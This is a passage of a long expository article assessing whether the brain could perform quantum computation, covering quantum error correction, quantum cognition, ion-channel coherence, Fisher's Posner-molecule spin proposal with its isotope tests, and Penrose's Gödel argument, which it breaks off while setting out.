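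A digital computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit can destroy its superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine entangles auxiliary qubits with small groups of the physical qubits and measures only the auxiliaries. The results show where an error has occurred without revealing the stored state.

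For the surface code, a common scheme that arranges qubits in a grid, the logical error rate is roughly

$$\varepsilon_d\propto\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{thr}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

where $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{\text{thr}}$ the threshold, and $d$ the code distance, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without detection. A code of distance $d$ uses $2d^2-1$ physical qubits. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.7 to 1.1%. Below it, a larger code makes fewer errors. Above it, a larger code makes more, because the extra parts introduce more errors than they help to correct.

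Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) gave the first clear demonstration below the threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. On their superconducting chip, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time they increased the code distance by two. Their distance-7 code used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit, with an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. If the trend continued, an error rate of $10^{-10}$ would take a distance of about 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. The experiment stored a logical qubit but didn't compute with it.

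Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, spread two logical qubits over 20 ions and measured about $4.6\times10^{-5}$ errors per logical qubit per cycle. That is about a thirtieth of Google's rate, although the two machines' cycles aren't directly comparable. Operations on the encoded pair had an error rate of $2.8\times10^{-4}$, compared with $1.2\times10^{-3}$ for unprotected qubits. The error rate for stored qubits is still several hundred thousand times too high for the low end of Troyer's range. Designers are also reducing the number of qubits required. *CUDA-Q Logical* (2026) cites an estimate from the same year that 10,000 atomic qubits could run Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers.

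Error correction weakens the simplest argument from decoherence. Google's logical qubit outlasted all of its physical qubits, so a thought that takes a tenth of a second wouldn't need tubulins that stay coherent that long. But each operation would have to take less than about a hundredth of the decoherence time, or errors would occur too often to be corrected. With Tegmark's estimate of $10^{-13}$ seconds for microtubules, an operation could last about $10^{-15}$ seconds, which is less time than the atoms in any molecule take to vibrate once. With the $10^{-4}$ seconds that his critics calculated, an operation could last about a microsecond.

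### Problems that quantum computers solve faster

Shor's algorithm factors numbers in a time that grows as a power of their length, whereas the time for every known classical method grows much faster. Quantum computers should also be far better at simulating molecules and materials. Grover's algorithm can search an unsorted list of a million items in about 1,000 steps. Researchers hope for gains in optimisation too, but these are less certain.

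Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for perception, memory or language. Recalling a memory resembles a search, but Grover's algorithm would need access to all stored memories in superposition, and synapses are far too large and too exposed to their surroundings for that. The brain also doesn't check its memories one at a time, like the classical search in this comparison, because a cue can act on many neurons at once. Conventional chips now recognise faces and hold conversations, so these tasks don't require quantum hardware, even if brains perform them on much less power.

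*Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues, 2006) points out that there is no evidence of people factoring large numbers quickly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a quantum process might be unavailable for deliberate arithmetic, just as the visual system solves geometrical problems that most people couldn't solve on paper. The paper makes a better point that a quantum algorithm's advantage may appear only for large inputs. For example, a method that takes $9000n^7$ steps is slower than one that takes $2^n$ steps until $n$ reaches 54, and everyday problems may be smaller than that.

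### The case against a quantum computer in the brain

Litt and colleagues compare explaining thought by quantum mechanics to explaining flight by the atomic bonds in feathers. The bonds matter to a wing only through its shape, stiffness and strength, and anyone who knows those can ignore the bonds. Their main argument that neurons are similar has three premises:

1. Neurons carry information in the timing of their impulses, and timing finer than about a millisecond adds almost nothing. Even the barn owl's hearing, an extreme case, is precise only to microseconds.
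2. Superpositions in neurons and microtubules last $10^{-13}$ seconds or less.
3. Events that are so much shorter than the signals average out as noise.

Litt and colleagues conclude that quantum events don't contribute to information processing in the brain. Hagan and colleagues dispute the second premise. The third isn't true of brief events that leave a lasting product, as in the proposed bird compass. A single channel opening can also tip a neuron into firing. Litt and colleagues accept this but class the effect as noise.

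Litt and colleagues begin their biological argument by noting that quantum computers need isolation and, usually, extreme cold. Brains are warm and wet, and they have to keep working after a moderate blow to the head. Litt and colleagues add that quantum error correction is too contrived to have evolved, and that natural selection would be unlikely to build something so fragile without a clear benefit. They also ask why microtubules should compute in brains when carrots have them too.

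The objection about carrots isn't decisive, since plants also have ion channels, which neurons use to process information. But the theory's proponents still need to explain what neurons do differently with their microtubules. Quantum computation doesn't strictly require cold. Litt and colleagues themselves mention simple quantum computers that use nuclear spins at room temperature, and Matthew Fisher's proposal for the brain relies on nuclear spins for a similar reason. Litt and colleagues also argue that neither consciousness nor mathematical insight requires a quantum explanation, so the burden of proof is on those who propose one.

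Koch and Hepp (2006) argue in *Quantum mechanics in the brain* that quantum computation needs coherent states that are well isolated from their surroundings, whereas the brain is "a 300-degrees Kelvin tissue strongly coupled to its environment". Coherent states in the brain should therefore decohere before they can compute anything. This argument is weak in moving from the tissue to its parts, because the tissue as a whole can be strongly coupled to its environment without everything inside it being so. Nuclear spins are the obvious exception. But a spin that hardly interacts with its surroundings is also hard for a neuron to control or read, which makes DiVincenzo's other requirements harder to meet.

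### Whether evolution could have found another way

Koch remains sceptical but has since joined a collaboration with Google Quantum AI to look for quantum effects in the brain. Siegel (2024), writing for the Allen Institute, where Koch works, quotes him as saying that evolution can exploit "anything that isn't ruled out by the laws of physics". On this view, brain tissue could perform quantum computation even though it doesn't resemble a superconducting chip, because evolution might use quantum resources that engineers haven't thought of.

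This is a good reply to the claim that quantum computation in tissue is impossible, but it does less to show that such computation is likely. Evolution works by small steps that are each useful, or at least not too harmful. Error correction does harm until the physical error rate is below the threshold, so an organism with noisy quantum parts would gain nothing by evolving half of a correction system. The parts would first have to become very reliable for some other reason.

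An organism could avoid this problem by using coherence without error correction, as birds may do in their magnetic compass. But an uncorrected computation with one error per thousand operations would be limited to about a thousand operations, and if it used only 20 or 30 qubits, an ordinary laptop could simulate it.

Hagan and colleagues suggested that microtubules have error correction. A microtubule's wall is a lattice of tubulins in 13 columns, and other paths through the lattice wind around the tube in left- and right-handed spirals. They proposed that computation runs along the columns while error-correcting codes run along the spirals. They drew on codes that place qubits on the surface of a doughnut, where computation and correction can follow different directions. The numbers of rows in the two sets of spirals are successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two, as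 in 5, 8, 13), and Penrose has suggested that this might be ideal for error correction.

Error correction requires more than a lattice, however. Google's chip has a grid of qubits, but it corrects errors only by repeatedly measuring the auxiliary qubits and working out from the results which errors have occurred. To make the suggestion testable, its supporters would have to specify which joint states of the tubulins store information, which molecules act as auxiliaries, and what process measures those molecules, resets them and acts on the results, with an error rate below the code's threshold. Hagan and colleagues give none of these details. The tube's narrowness would also limit error correction. In a surface code with one qubit per tubulin, a chain of about 13 errors around the tube could corrupt the stored state undetected, so the distance could be at most about 13. With Google's suppression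 factor, even a distance of 13 would reduce errors only about tenfold compared with Google's distance-7 code.

### Quantum models of judgement

Some psychologists use the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people make judgements, a field called quantum cognition. Tresp, Li and colleagues (2025) stress in *Bayes or Heisenberg* that the field assumes no microscopic quantum processes in the brain, although its name can be confused with the idea of a quantum brain.

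One of the main subjects of quantum cognition is the order effect, in which people's answers depend on the order of the questions. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, but 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. Gore's figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. A model in which people just report fixed opinions can't explain this. In the quantum model, a person's state of mind is a vector. Answering "yes" to question A applies a projection operator $P$ to that vector, and answering "yes" to question B applies another, $Q$. The first answer changes the state that the second question acts on, so the order matters whenever $PQ\neq QP$.

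The model also makes a prediction with no adjustable numbers, known as the QQ equality. The probability that someone gives the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, should not depend on the order:

$$p(A_{\text{yes}}B_{\text{yes}})+p(A_{\text{no}}B_{\text{no}})=p(B_{\text{yes}}A_{\text{yes}})+p(B_{\text{no}}A_{\text{no}})$$

To see why, let $1-P$ and $1-Q$ stand for the "no" answers. The operator for matching answers when A comes first is

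$$PQP+(1-P)(1-Q)(1-P)=1-P-Q+PQ+QP$$

and swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. In 2014, Wang and colleagues tested the equality on about 70 national surveys in the United States and found that it held closely. This is an impressive result for a prediction without fitted parameters.

This pattern is not evidence of quantum hardware in the brain, because ordinary processes, such as a program on a laptop, can also produce it. Suppose that everyone has a fixed opinion of both Clinton and Gore, but that 40% of those who would have given two different answers change the second to match the first. The share of matching answers is then the same in either order, so the QQ equality holds exactly. Clinton would gain about 7 points from coming second and Gore would lose about 7, close to the 7 and 8 in the poll.

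In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove that essentially any data from a sequence of decisions has a classical model, as long as making a decision can change the state of mind. The usual quantum models are often simpler than these classical ones, which is a reason for psychologists to use them. But Tull and Ozawa note that these quantum models can't produce both order effects and the consistency of people who answer a question, answer a different one, and then repeat their first answer when asked the first question again.

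Some researchers suggest that stronger evidence against classical models would come from pairs of simultaneous decisions whose correlations exceed Bell's limit. Even that wouldn't establish entanglement in a brain, because Bell's argument assumes that neither side can influence the other, and parts of the same brain exchange signals within milliseconds. A quantum computer in the brain also wouldn't have to produce strange judgements, since a quantum computer that adds two numbers gives the ordinary sum.

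## Ion channels, synapses and nuclear spins as possible sites of quantum effects

Several proposals for quantum effects in neurons apply standard quantum mechanics to a particular place in the cell, such as the pore of an ion channel or the nucleus of a phosphorus atom. Each needs coherence that lasts long enough for its mechanism to work, and some way for the result to change a nerve impulse. The required coherence times range from a fraction of a picosecond ($10^{-12}$ seconds) for an electron to seconds or longer for an atomic nucleus.

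### Potassium ions in the filter of an ion channel

One proposed site is the potassium channel, the kind of ion channel that ends a nerve impulse. Most of the work concerns KcsA, a potassium channel from a soil bacterium. Its narrowest part, the selectivity filter, is much the same in all potassium channels. The filter is 1.2 nanometres long and 0.3 nanometres wide, so ions have to shed the eight water molecules surrounding each of them and pass through in single file. Oxygen atoms in the wall hold the ions at four sites about 0.24 nanometres apart. An open channel passes about 100 million ions per second, yet it favours potassium over sodium by at least 10,000 to 1, although the two ions differ in radius by only 0.038 nanometres.

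Potassium channels are usually thought to favour potassium over sodium because sodium binds water more tightly, so stripping the water away takes more energy. Vaziri and Plenio (2010), in *Quantum coherence in ion channels*, doubted that this was enough, because heat shakes the filter's atoms by more than the difference in size between the two ions. They suggested that a potassium ion moves through the filter partly as a wave. At body temperature its wavelength is about 0.05 nanometres, a fifth of the distance between sites, so the row of sites might diffract it, or the ion might tunnel from one site to the next. They calculated a tunnelling probability of $7\times10^{-5}$ per attempt, which at $10^{12}$ attempts per second comes close to the measured flow.

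This calculation appears to contain an error. The printed formula has Planck's constant $h$ where the standard one has $\hbar = h/2\pi$, and it omits a factor of two. Correcting both multiplies the exponent by $4\pi$ and lowers the probability to about $10^{-52}$. A second estimate in the same paper avoids the problem by treating two neighbouring sites as a pair of wells separated by a low barrier. It gives tunnelling rates between $10^5$ and $10^{10}$ per second for ions with roughly thermal energy.

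But heat can also carry an ion over the barrier. Vaziri and Plenio give barrier heights of about 1.7 to 8 times the thermal energy $kT$, and an ion crosses a barrier of height $E$ in a fraction $e^{-E/kT}$ of its attempts. At $10^{12}$ attempts per second, it would cross between $3\times10^8$ and $2\times10^{11}$ times per second. Thermal hopping is fast enough to explain the flow, so selectivity is the better reason to look for quantum effects.

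Estimates of how long the ion stays coherent also disagree. Vaziri and Plenio roughly estimated 1 to 10 nanoseconds. Salari, Naeij and Shafiee (2017), in *Quantum Interference and Selectivity through Biological Ion Channels*, counted collisions with the filter's wall and got about 0.1 nanoseconds, whereas an ion takes 10 to 20 nanoseconds to cross. They asked whether one ion could pass through two neighbouring channels at once and interfere with itself, as in the double-slit experiment. They judged this unlikely, because the channels would have to be within 5.9 nanometres of each other and the ion would have to stay coherent for the whole crossing. They did not rule it out, because an ion held tightly at a site might disturb the wall less than their classical simulation assumed.

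Their result is strong evidence against interference between channels, but weaker evidence against coherence during a single step inside one channel. *On the Classical Vibrational Coherence of Carbonyl Groups in the Selectivity Filter* (2015) estimates that such a step takes about a picosecond, well within Salari's limit. Johann Summhammer and colleagues simulated potassium ions in the filter as spreading waves on roughly this timescale, and found that the spreading increased conduction. However, *Functional quantum biology in photosynthesis and magnetoreception* (2012) points out that a moving charge makes the charges around it rearrange, which may couple the ion too strongly to its surroundings for coherence to survive. The 2015 paper also notes that nobody has shown why the coherence must be quantum, since the filter's atoms could vibrate in step classically.

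Vaziri and Plenio proposed testing for coherence by applying an oscillating electric field and varying its frequency. If ions move coherently, interference should sharply reduce the current at certain frequencies, while simple classical hopping predicts no such dips. A dip wouldn't be conclusive, because classical vibrations of the channel wall might also respond to particular frequencies. *Vibrational excitons in ionophores* (2011) therefore suggests observing the motion directly instead, with laser pulses that can resolve picoseconds. There is still little evidence for coherence. According to *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), classical models with realistic energies reproduce many features of conduction and selectivity, and few measurements could show an effect that requires coherence.

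Seifi, Soltanmanesh and Shafiee (2024), in *Mimicking classical noise in ion channels by quantum decoherence*, compared two models of an ion hopping in the filter, one where the ion becomes entangled with its surroundings and one where the surroundings are classical random noise. Coherence decayed in much the same way in both models when the noise was Gaussian and the hopping rate was high. This is relevant to the comparison with chips because it suggests that ordinary noise could replace the quantum surroundings in such a model, although the ion is a quantum particle in both versions.

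Coherence in the filter could affect an impulse by changing how easily potassium flows, and therefore how quickly the membrane recovers. Jedlicka describes a more ambitious proposal by Jim Al-Khalili and Johnjoe McFadden, in which coherent events in many channels both influence and respond to the electric fields that groups of neurons produce. Those fields affect when neurons fire, but they act through the membrane voltage, and a classical model that uses the channel's measured conductance already includes any effect of coherence on the average current. The proposal needs evidence that the current depends on the ion's phase in a way that a conductance can't capture.

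### Electron tunnelling at the synapse

At many synapses in the cortex, most impulses release no neurotransmitter. In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a random quantum event determines whether an impulse releases any. Neurotransmitter is stored in small packets called vesicles, which empty by fusing with the cell membrane. In their model, fusion begins when a very light particle tunnels through an energy barrier. Beck's later work treated the particle as an electron. Eccles, who believed that the mind was separate from the brain, hoped that the mind could raise the probability of tunnelling at many synapses at once without supplying energy.

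Only part of this proposal fits standard physics. Electrons can tunnel within proteins, and cells rely on this tunnelling to extract energy from food. But in standard quantum mechanics, the physical state determines the probability of tunnelling, so a mind that changed that probability directly would violate the theory, even if it used no energy.

The main physical objection to the tunnelling itself comes from heat. Tunnelling tends to dominate over thermal hopping when the particle's characteristic frequency $\omega$ satisfies

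$$\hbar\omega>kT$$

At body temperature, this requires an oscillation period shorter than about 0.15 picoseconds. An electron can easily meet this condition, but calcium ions and whole proteins usually can't, and transmitter release depends on both. Calcium must enter the cell, diffuse to a sensor protein and bind to it before other proteins pull the vesicle and the cell membrane together. Heat drives all of these steps. Thermal motion and random variation in the number of calcium ions that arrive can together explain why release sometimes fails. No known step in the process consists of an electron moving between molecules.

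Jedlicka also quotes Koch and Hepp's objection that transmission across a synapse involves thousands of ions and transmitter molecules, which would destroy any coherent state. This rules out sending a superposition to the next neuron, but Beck and Eccles's mechanism doesn't require that. In their mechanism, an electron either tunnels or doesn't, and the vesicle amplifies the result. If they were right about the electron, the synapse would show quantum randomness, and a pseudo-random number generator with the same odds could replace that randomness.

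### Phosphorus nuclei and calcium release

In *Quantum Cognition*, Matthew Fisher (2015) worked backwards from what quantum processing would require. He looked for a common biological atom whose nuclear spin could stay coherent for a long time, and then for molecules that could carry the spin, entangle it and read it out.

Nuclei with a spin greater than one half respond to electric fields, which fluctuate strongly in a cell. Of the common elements in biochemistry, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-half nuclei, and Fisher chose phosphorus. Inside cells, phosphorus is usually bound to oxygen as phosphate. In water, the phosphorus spin stays coherent for only about a second, because the phosphate also contains a hydrogen nucleus whose magnetism disturbs the spin.

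In Fisher's model, entanglement arises when an enzyme called pyrophosphatase splits pyrophosphate, a molecule made of two joined phosphates. The molecule must first rotate inside the enzyme, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and the two final positions differ only by a swap of two identical phosphorus nuclei. If the nuclear spins are in the singlet state, the entangled state that gives opposite results along every axis, the amplitudes for the two rotations reinforce each other. In the three other basic states, called triplets, the amplitudes cancel and the molecule does not rotate. The enzyme would therefore release mostly entangled pairs of phosphates. The cancellation is complete only if the two rotations are equally easy, which is an idealisation.

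The phosphates then combine with calcium to form Posner molecules, clusters about a nanometre across that contain nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they don't disturb the phosphorus spins. If two entangled phosphates end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled too.

Fisher suggests that neurons take up Posner molecules while recycling vesicles. After a vesicle has released its transmitter, the neuron pulls it back in along with some outside fluid, which could contain the molecules. The vesicle then becomes acidic and the molecules fall apart. A transport protein might carry the phosphates into the cell, where they could form new Posner molecules. This would have to happen within about a second, because the phosphates are unprotected outside the molecules.

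Fisher's mechanism for reading out the spins relies on the threefold symmetry of the Posner molecule. The molecule's spin state has a pseudo-spin of $-1$, 0 or $+1$, which describes how the state changes when the molecule makes a third of a turn. Two Posner molecules can bind only if their pseudo-spins add up to zero. Once bound, they stop rotating, water breaks them up more easily, and together they release 18 calcium ions. Calcium triggers neurotransmitter release, so this could make the next neuron more likely to fire.

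Suppose that one neuron contains molecules $a$ and $b$, and another contains $a'$ and $b'$. Suppose also that $a$ and $a'$ are entangled so that their labels are always opposite, with all three values equally likely, and that the same holds for $b$ and $b'$. The labels of $a$ and $b$ add up to zero a third of the time, and when they do, the labels of $a'$ and $b'$ also add up to zero. Both pairs can therefore bind with probability 1/3, compared with 1/9 if the molecules were independent. The two neurons would tend to release extra calcium together without exchanging a signal.

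However, this correlation doesn't need entanglement. Fisher's formula for the two reactions contains only the squared sizes of the amplitudes, so molecules that carried fixed opposite labels from the start would give the same result. The neurons would have to use the phases as well to produce an effect that no classical substitute could match. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out what information processing the spins could do in principle, but it assumes the physical processes that Fisher postulated, which nobody has shown to happen in a neuron.

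The calcium signal of 18 ions is also small, since a single calcium channel typically lets in a few hundred ions during an impulse. The 18 ions would matter only if they appeared very close to a vesicle that was nearly ready to fuse.

Khonkhodzhaev, Maglakelidze and colleagues (2024), in *Persistence of Correlations in Neurotransmitter Transport through the Synaptic Cleft*, simulated a later step, the diffusion of transmitter across the 20-nanometre gap. They released one molecule at each of two synapses at the same moment and compared the arrival times. Their formula gives a spread of about 40 microseconds, which is short compared with an impulse, so the correlation in timing persists. The simulation assumes simultaneous release, so it would apply equally to two synapses that an ordinary signal had triggered together.

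### How long the spins stay entangled

Fisher's first estimate for the spins in a Posner molecule, about a day, came from the molecule's rapid tumbling. Hydrogen nuclei in the surrounding water disturb each phosphorus spin at a rate $f_{\text{dip}}$ of about $10^3$ per second, but the molecule tumbles at a rate $f_{\text{rot}}$ of about $10^{11}$ per second, so the disturbances mostly average out:

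$$t\approx\frac{f_{\text{rot}}}{f_{\text{dip}}^2}\approx10^5\text{ seconds}$$

In *Posner molecules*, Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017) supported the idea of very long coherence with calculations of the molecule's structure and raised the estimated coherence time to 21 days.

In *Posner qubits*, Player and Hore (2018) found a much stronger disturbance inside the molecule. Each phosphorus nucleus has five phosphorus neighbours about half a nanometre away, and their magnetism limits how long two Posner molecules can stay entangled to about 37 minutes. Player and Hore expected the real figure to be much lower. The spins relax faster when the molecule tumbles more slowly, as it would in a thick fluid or when stuck to a protein. Dissolved oxygen, which is magnetic, would also disturb the spins, and an entangled phosphate could swap places with an unentangled one from the surrounding fluid.

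Player and Hore found that even without these disturbances, the six nuclei in each molecule constantly exchange their spin states, which spreads the original pair's entanglement over all twelve nuclei. Two spins count as entangled if the probability of finding them in the singlet state is above 1/2. Within a second, this probability fell to 1/4 for the original pair, the value for completely random spins, and it rose above 1/2 again only occasionally.

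Fisher could reply that his readout depends on the pseudo-spin of the whole molecule, not on any single pair of nuclei. In a perfectly symmetric molecule, exchanges among the six spins leave the pseudo-spin unchanged. The proposal therefore depends on the Posner molecule being symmetric, and later simulations suggest that it isn't. Agarwal, Kattnig and colleagues (2022), in *The Biological Qubit*, describe a cluster that keeps changing shape and mostly has low symmetry. They calculated how the spins would behave in 102 of these shapes. In 95% of them, two nuclei in separate molecules lost their entanglement in less than a second. In the best case, it briefly reappeared after 119 seconds.

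In the same calculations, the spins of a smaller cluster, the calcium phosphate dimer, stayed entangled much longer, for hundreds of seconds, mainly because fewer nuclei were exchanging states. The dimer has six calcium ions and four phosphates. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) also treats dimers as a possible replacement for Posner molecules. Dimers would preserve the memory but may not support the rest of the mechanism, since Fisher designed the binding step around the threefold symmetry of the larger molecule. Agarwal and colleagues say that the presence of dimers in living tissue still needs investigation, and that nobody has yet clearly observed a single isolated Posner molecule.

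### Tests with isotopes

Isotopes of an element have nearly the same chemistry but can have different nuclear spins. If changing only the isotope alters an animal's behaviour, nuclear spin might be the reason. This makes Fisher's proposal easier to test than most quantum theories of the brain.

Fisher was particularly interested in lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder. Two lithium ions might replace the calcium ion at the centre of a Posner molecule and disturb the phosphorus spins. The spin of lithium-7 responds to electric fields much more strongly than that of lithium-6, so the two isotopes might have different effects. Fisher cited a 1986 experiment in which rat mothers that received lithium-6 were unusually alert, while those that received lithium-7 were less alert than normal, and he called for a replication. In 2020, he, the psychologist Aaron Ettenberg and colleagues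 reported that the isotopes had different effects on rats made hyperactive by ketamine.

In *Lithium isotopes differentially modify mitochondrial amorphous calcium phosphate cluster size distribution*, Deline, Straub and colleagues (2023), including Fisher, tested how lithium affects calcium storage in mouse mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy. Lithium-7 had the stronger effect on how much calcium the mitochondria could hold, but lithium-6 was better at delaying the point at which an overload makes their membranes leak. The isotopes also changed the sizes of calcium phosphate particles in a test tube. These results make a link between lithium and calcium phosphate more plausible, but they don't show that spin is responsible, because lithium-7 is also about 17% heavier than lithium-6, a large difference for isotopes. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma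 and Wang (2026) mention another test-tube study, in which researchers attributed small isotope effects to zero-point energy, which depends on mass.

Calcium provides a more direct test of Fisher's proposal. Almost all natural calcium has no nuclear spin, but calcium-43 has a spin of 7/2 and should disturb the phosphorus nuclei next to it. In an experiment described by Ma and Wang, researchers lowered the calcium level in the brains of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia, and then injected either calcium-40 or calcium-43. Both isotopes reversed the deepening, with no significant difference between them. This counts against the proposal, although a short exposure may not have put much calcium-43 into the relevant clusters. Fisher had suggested feeding it to animals over a long period.

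In 2018, Na Li and colleagues compared four isotopes of xenon, a chemically inert gas that works as an anaesthetic, by measuring how much of each it took to stop mice from righting themselves after being turned over. Xenon-132 and xenon-134, which have no nuclear spin, worked at about 70% of atmospheric pressure. Xenon-129 and xenon-131, which have spin, required about 100%. Mass seems a poor explanation for the difference, even though the lighter isotopes were the weaker ones. Xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%, yet most of the change in potency falls between them, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 differ more in mass and hardly at all in potency.

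If this result holds up, it is good evidence that nuclear spin can affect how a drug acts on the brain, but weaker evidence for Fisher's proposal, which concerns phosphorus in calcium phosphate. In their April 2026 review, Ma and Wang still call for independent tests of both the xenon and the lithium results, and they say that ordinary differences in how the drugs spread or bind might explain them.

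### Radical pairs

Radical pairs are another possible spin-based explanation of the isotope results. A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron. When a reaction creates two radicals together, their electron spins often start in a singlet state, and the magnetism of nearby nuclei makes the pair switch between singlet and triplet states. Singlet and triplet pairs form different products, so nuclear spins and external magnetic fields both influence how much of each product the cell makes. Biologists have proposed the same mechanism for the magnetic compass of birds.

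The electron spins need to stay coherent for only about a microsecond, whereas Fisher's proposal requires coherence for seconds or minutes. Ma and Wang cite radical-pair models for lithium and xenon. In the xenon model, the gas helps an electron move between molecules, and the spin of the xenon nucleus then affects the resulting radical pair.

The radical-pair model predicts that xenon's potency as an anaesthetic depends on magnetic field strength, which researchers could test by repeating the mouse experiment in fields of different strengths. Explanations based on mass or on how the gas spreads through the body predict no change. A field effect alone would not be conclusive, because strong fields can affect living tissue in other ways, but the model also predicts how the effect should vary with the isotope and the field strength.

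A confirmed radical pair would be a clear case of functional coherence in the nervous system, but not of quantum computation, because each pair acts separately. A classical model with the correct yields for each isotope and field strength could replace the radical pair.

### Entangled photons in myelin

Myelin is the fatty insulation around many nerve fibres. In 2024, Zefei Liu, Yong-Cong Chen and Ping Ao calculated that it could act as a cavity for infrared light and help its molecules emit entangled pairs of photons. The photons would come from vibrating bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which are plentiful in fat. A bond that drops two steps in energy can emit two photons in succession, and the researchers predict that many of these pairs are entangled. They suggest that such photons could help synchronise neurons.

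The proposal is purely theoretical, and both producing and detecting the photons would be difficult. In a liquid, a vibrating bond usually passes its energy to its neighbours as heat within picoseconds, whereas emitting an infrared photon typically takes milliseconds or longer, so only a tiny fraction of the vibrations would produce a photon. Water absorbs infrared light of this wavelength within a few tens of micrometres, so the photons wouldn't travel far outside the myelin. No known receiver would turn the arrival of such a photon into a change in firing. Even with a receiver, the entanglement could at most correlate events that were otherwise random.

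### A Schrödinger-like equation for neurons

A neuron's voltage fluctuates randomly below the firing threshold, much like a speck of dust jostled by water molecules. Physics World's *Quantum behaviour in brain neurons looks theoretically possible* reports that the theoretical physicist Partha Ghose and the neuroscientist Dimitris Pinotsis rewrote the classical equations for these fluctuations in the form of the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. They did the same for the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a standard simplified model of how a neuron fires. Their version contains a "neuronal constant" in place of Planck's constant.

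They built on work by the mathematician Edward Nelson, who derived the Schrödinger equation from a kind of random motion in 1966. In the simplest case, the probability $p$ that a randomly drifting voltage has the value $V$ obeys the first of these equations, while a free quantum particle obeys the second:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=D\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial V^2}\qquad\qquad i\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial t}=-D\frac{\partial^2\psi}{\partial V^2}$$

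Here $D$ sets how fast the spreading happens. The equations look alike, but the factor $i$ changes how different routes to the same voltage combine. In the first equation they can only add up, while in the second they can cancel, because $\psi$ is an amplitude. To get from ordinary random motion to the second equation, Nelson had to assume a special, frictionless kind of motion. A neuron's membrane constantly loses energy through its leaks, so this assumption may not apply to it.

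Pinotsis took the result as a sign that quantum phenomena, including entanglement, might survive at larger scales, but the mathematics alone doesn't support that. If the new equation is equivalent to the classical one, it makes the same predictions, which a classical simulation of the noise already reproduces. The neuronal constant would then be just another measure of the size of the fluctuations. To be more than a rewriting, the theory has to predict something that the classical equations don't. Ghose and Pinotsis suggest one candidate, a set of distinct energy levels for neurons, and hope neuroscientists will help them look for it.

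## Penrose's argument that understanding cannot be computed

Roger Penrose started from a theorem about mathematics, whereas the proposals about ion channels, synapses and nuclear spins start from a part of the cell and how quantum physics might affect what it does. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalls learning the details of the theorem in a Cambridge logic course in 1952 or 1953, when he was a graduate student. Until then he had held a view close to what is now called strong AI, roughly the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. The theorem convinced him that human understanding goes beyond computation.

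Penrose first argues that no computer program could match what mathematicians can understand. From this he concludes that the brain must use physics that no program can simulate, which he believes nobody has discovered yet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, some critics reject the first step and others doubt that the second follows from it.

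### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof, precise enough that a computer could list the axioms and check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and the logician Barkley Rosser later strengthened it slightly to this:

> If a formal system F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, then there is a statement of arithmetic that F can neither prove nor disprove.

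Gödel's example is a statement, G(F), that amounts to "F does not prove this statement". Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so this claim about proofs is also a claim about numbers. Suppose F proved G(F). F could then also prove by calculation that such a proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

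F can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it can't. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Penrose prefers a version about computer programs. Let A be a reliable program for detecting programs that never stop. Given the numbers $q$ and $n$, A halts only if program $q$ runs forever on input $n$. Now let $k$ be the number of the program that takes any number $n$ and runs A on the pair $(n,n)$. Running program $k$ on input $k$ is the same as running A on $(k,k)$. If that run halted, A would have halted even though program $k$ doesn't run forever on $k$, and A would be unreliable. So the run never halts. Anyone who knows that A is reliable can therefore know that program $k$ runs forever on $k$, which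 A can never detect.

### The argument of *The Emperor's New Mind*

The philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue against mechanical minds in 1961, and Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It concerns what mathematicians could establish in principle, with unlimited time and paper, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the statements that human mathematicians could establish.
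2. Mathematicians' methods are sound, meaning that they establish only truths.
3. Mathematicians could recognise F as their own system and see that it is consistent.
4. They could therefore see that G(F) is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
6. Mathematicians could therefore establish something that F does not prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Every program that prints out theorems corresponds to a formal system, so if the premises hold for every F, no program matches the mathematicians.

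In his second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded more carefully that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm". He noted in 1996 that none of his nine critics had disputed this. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

### Mathematicians who make mistakes

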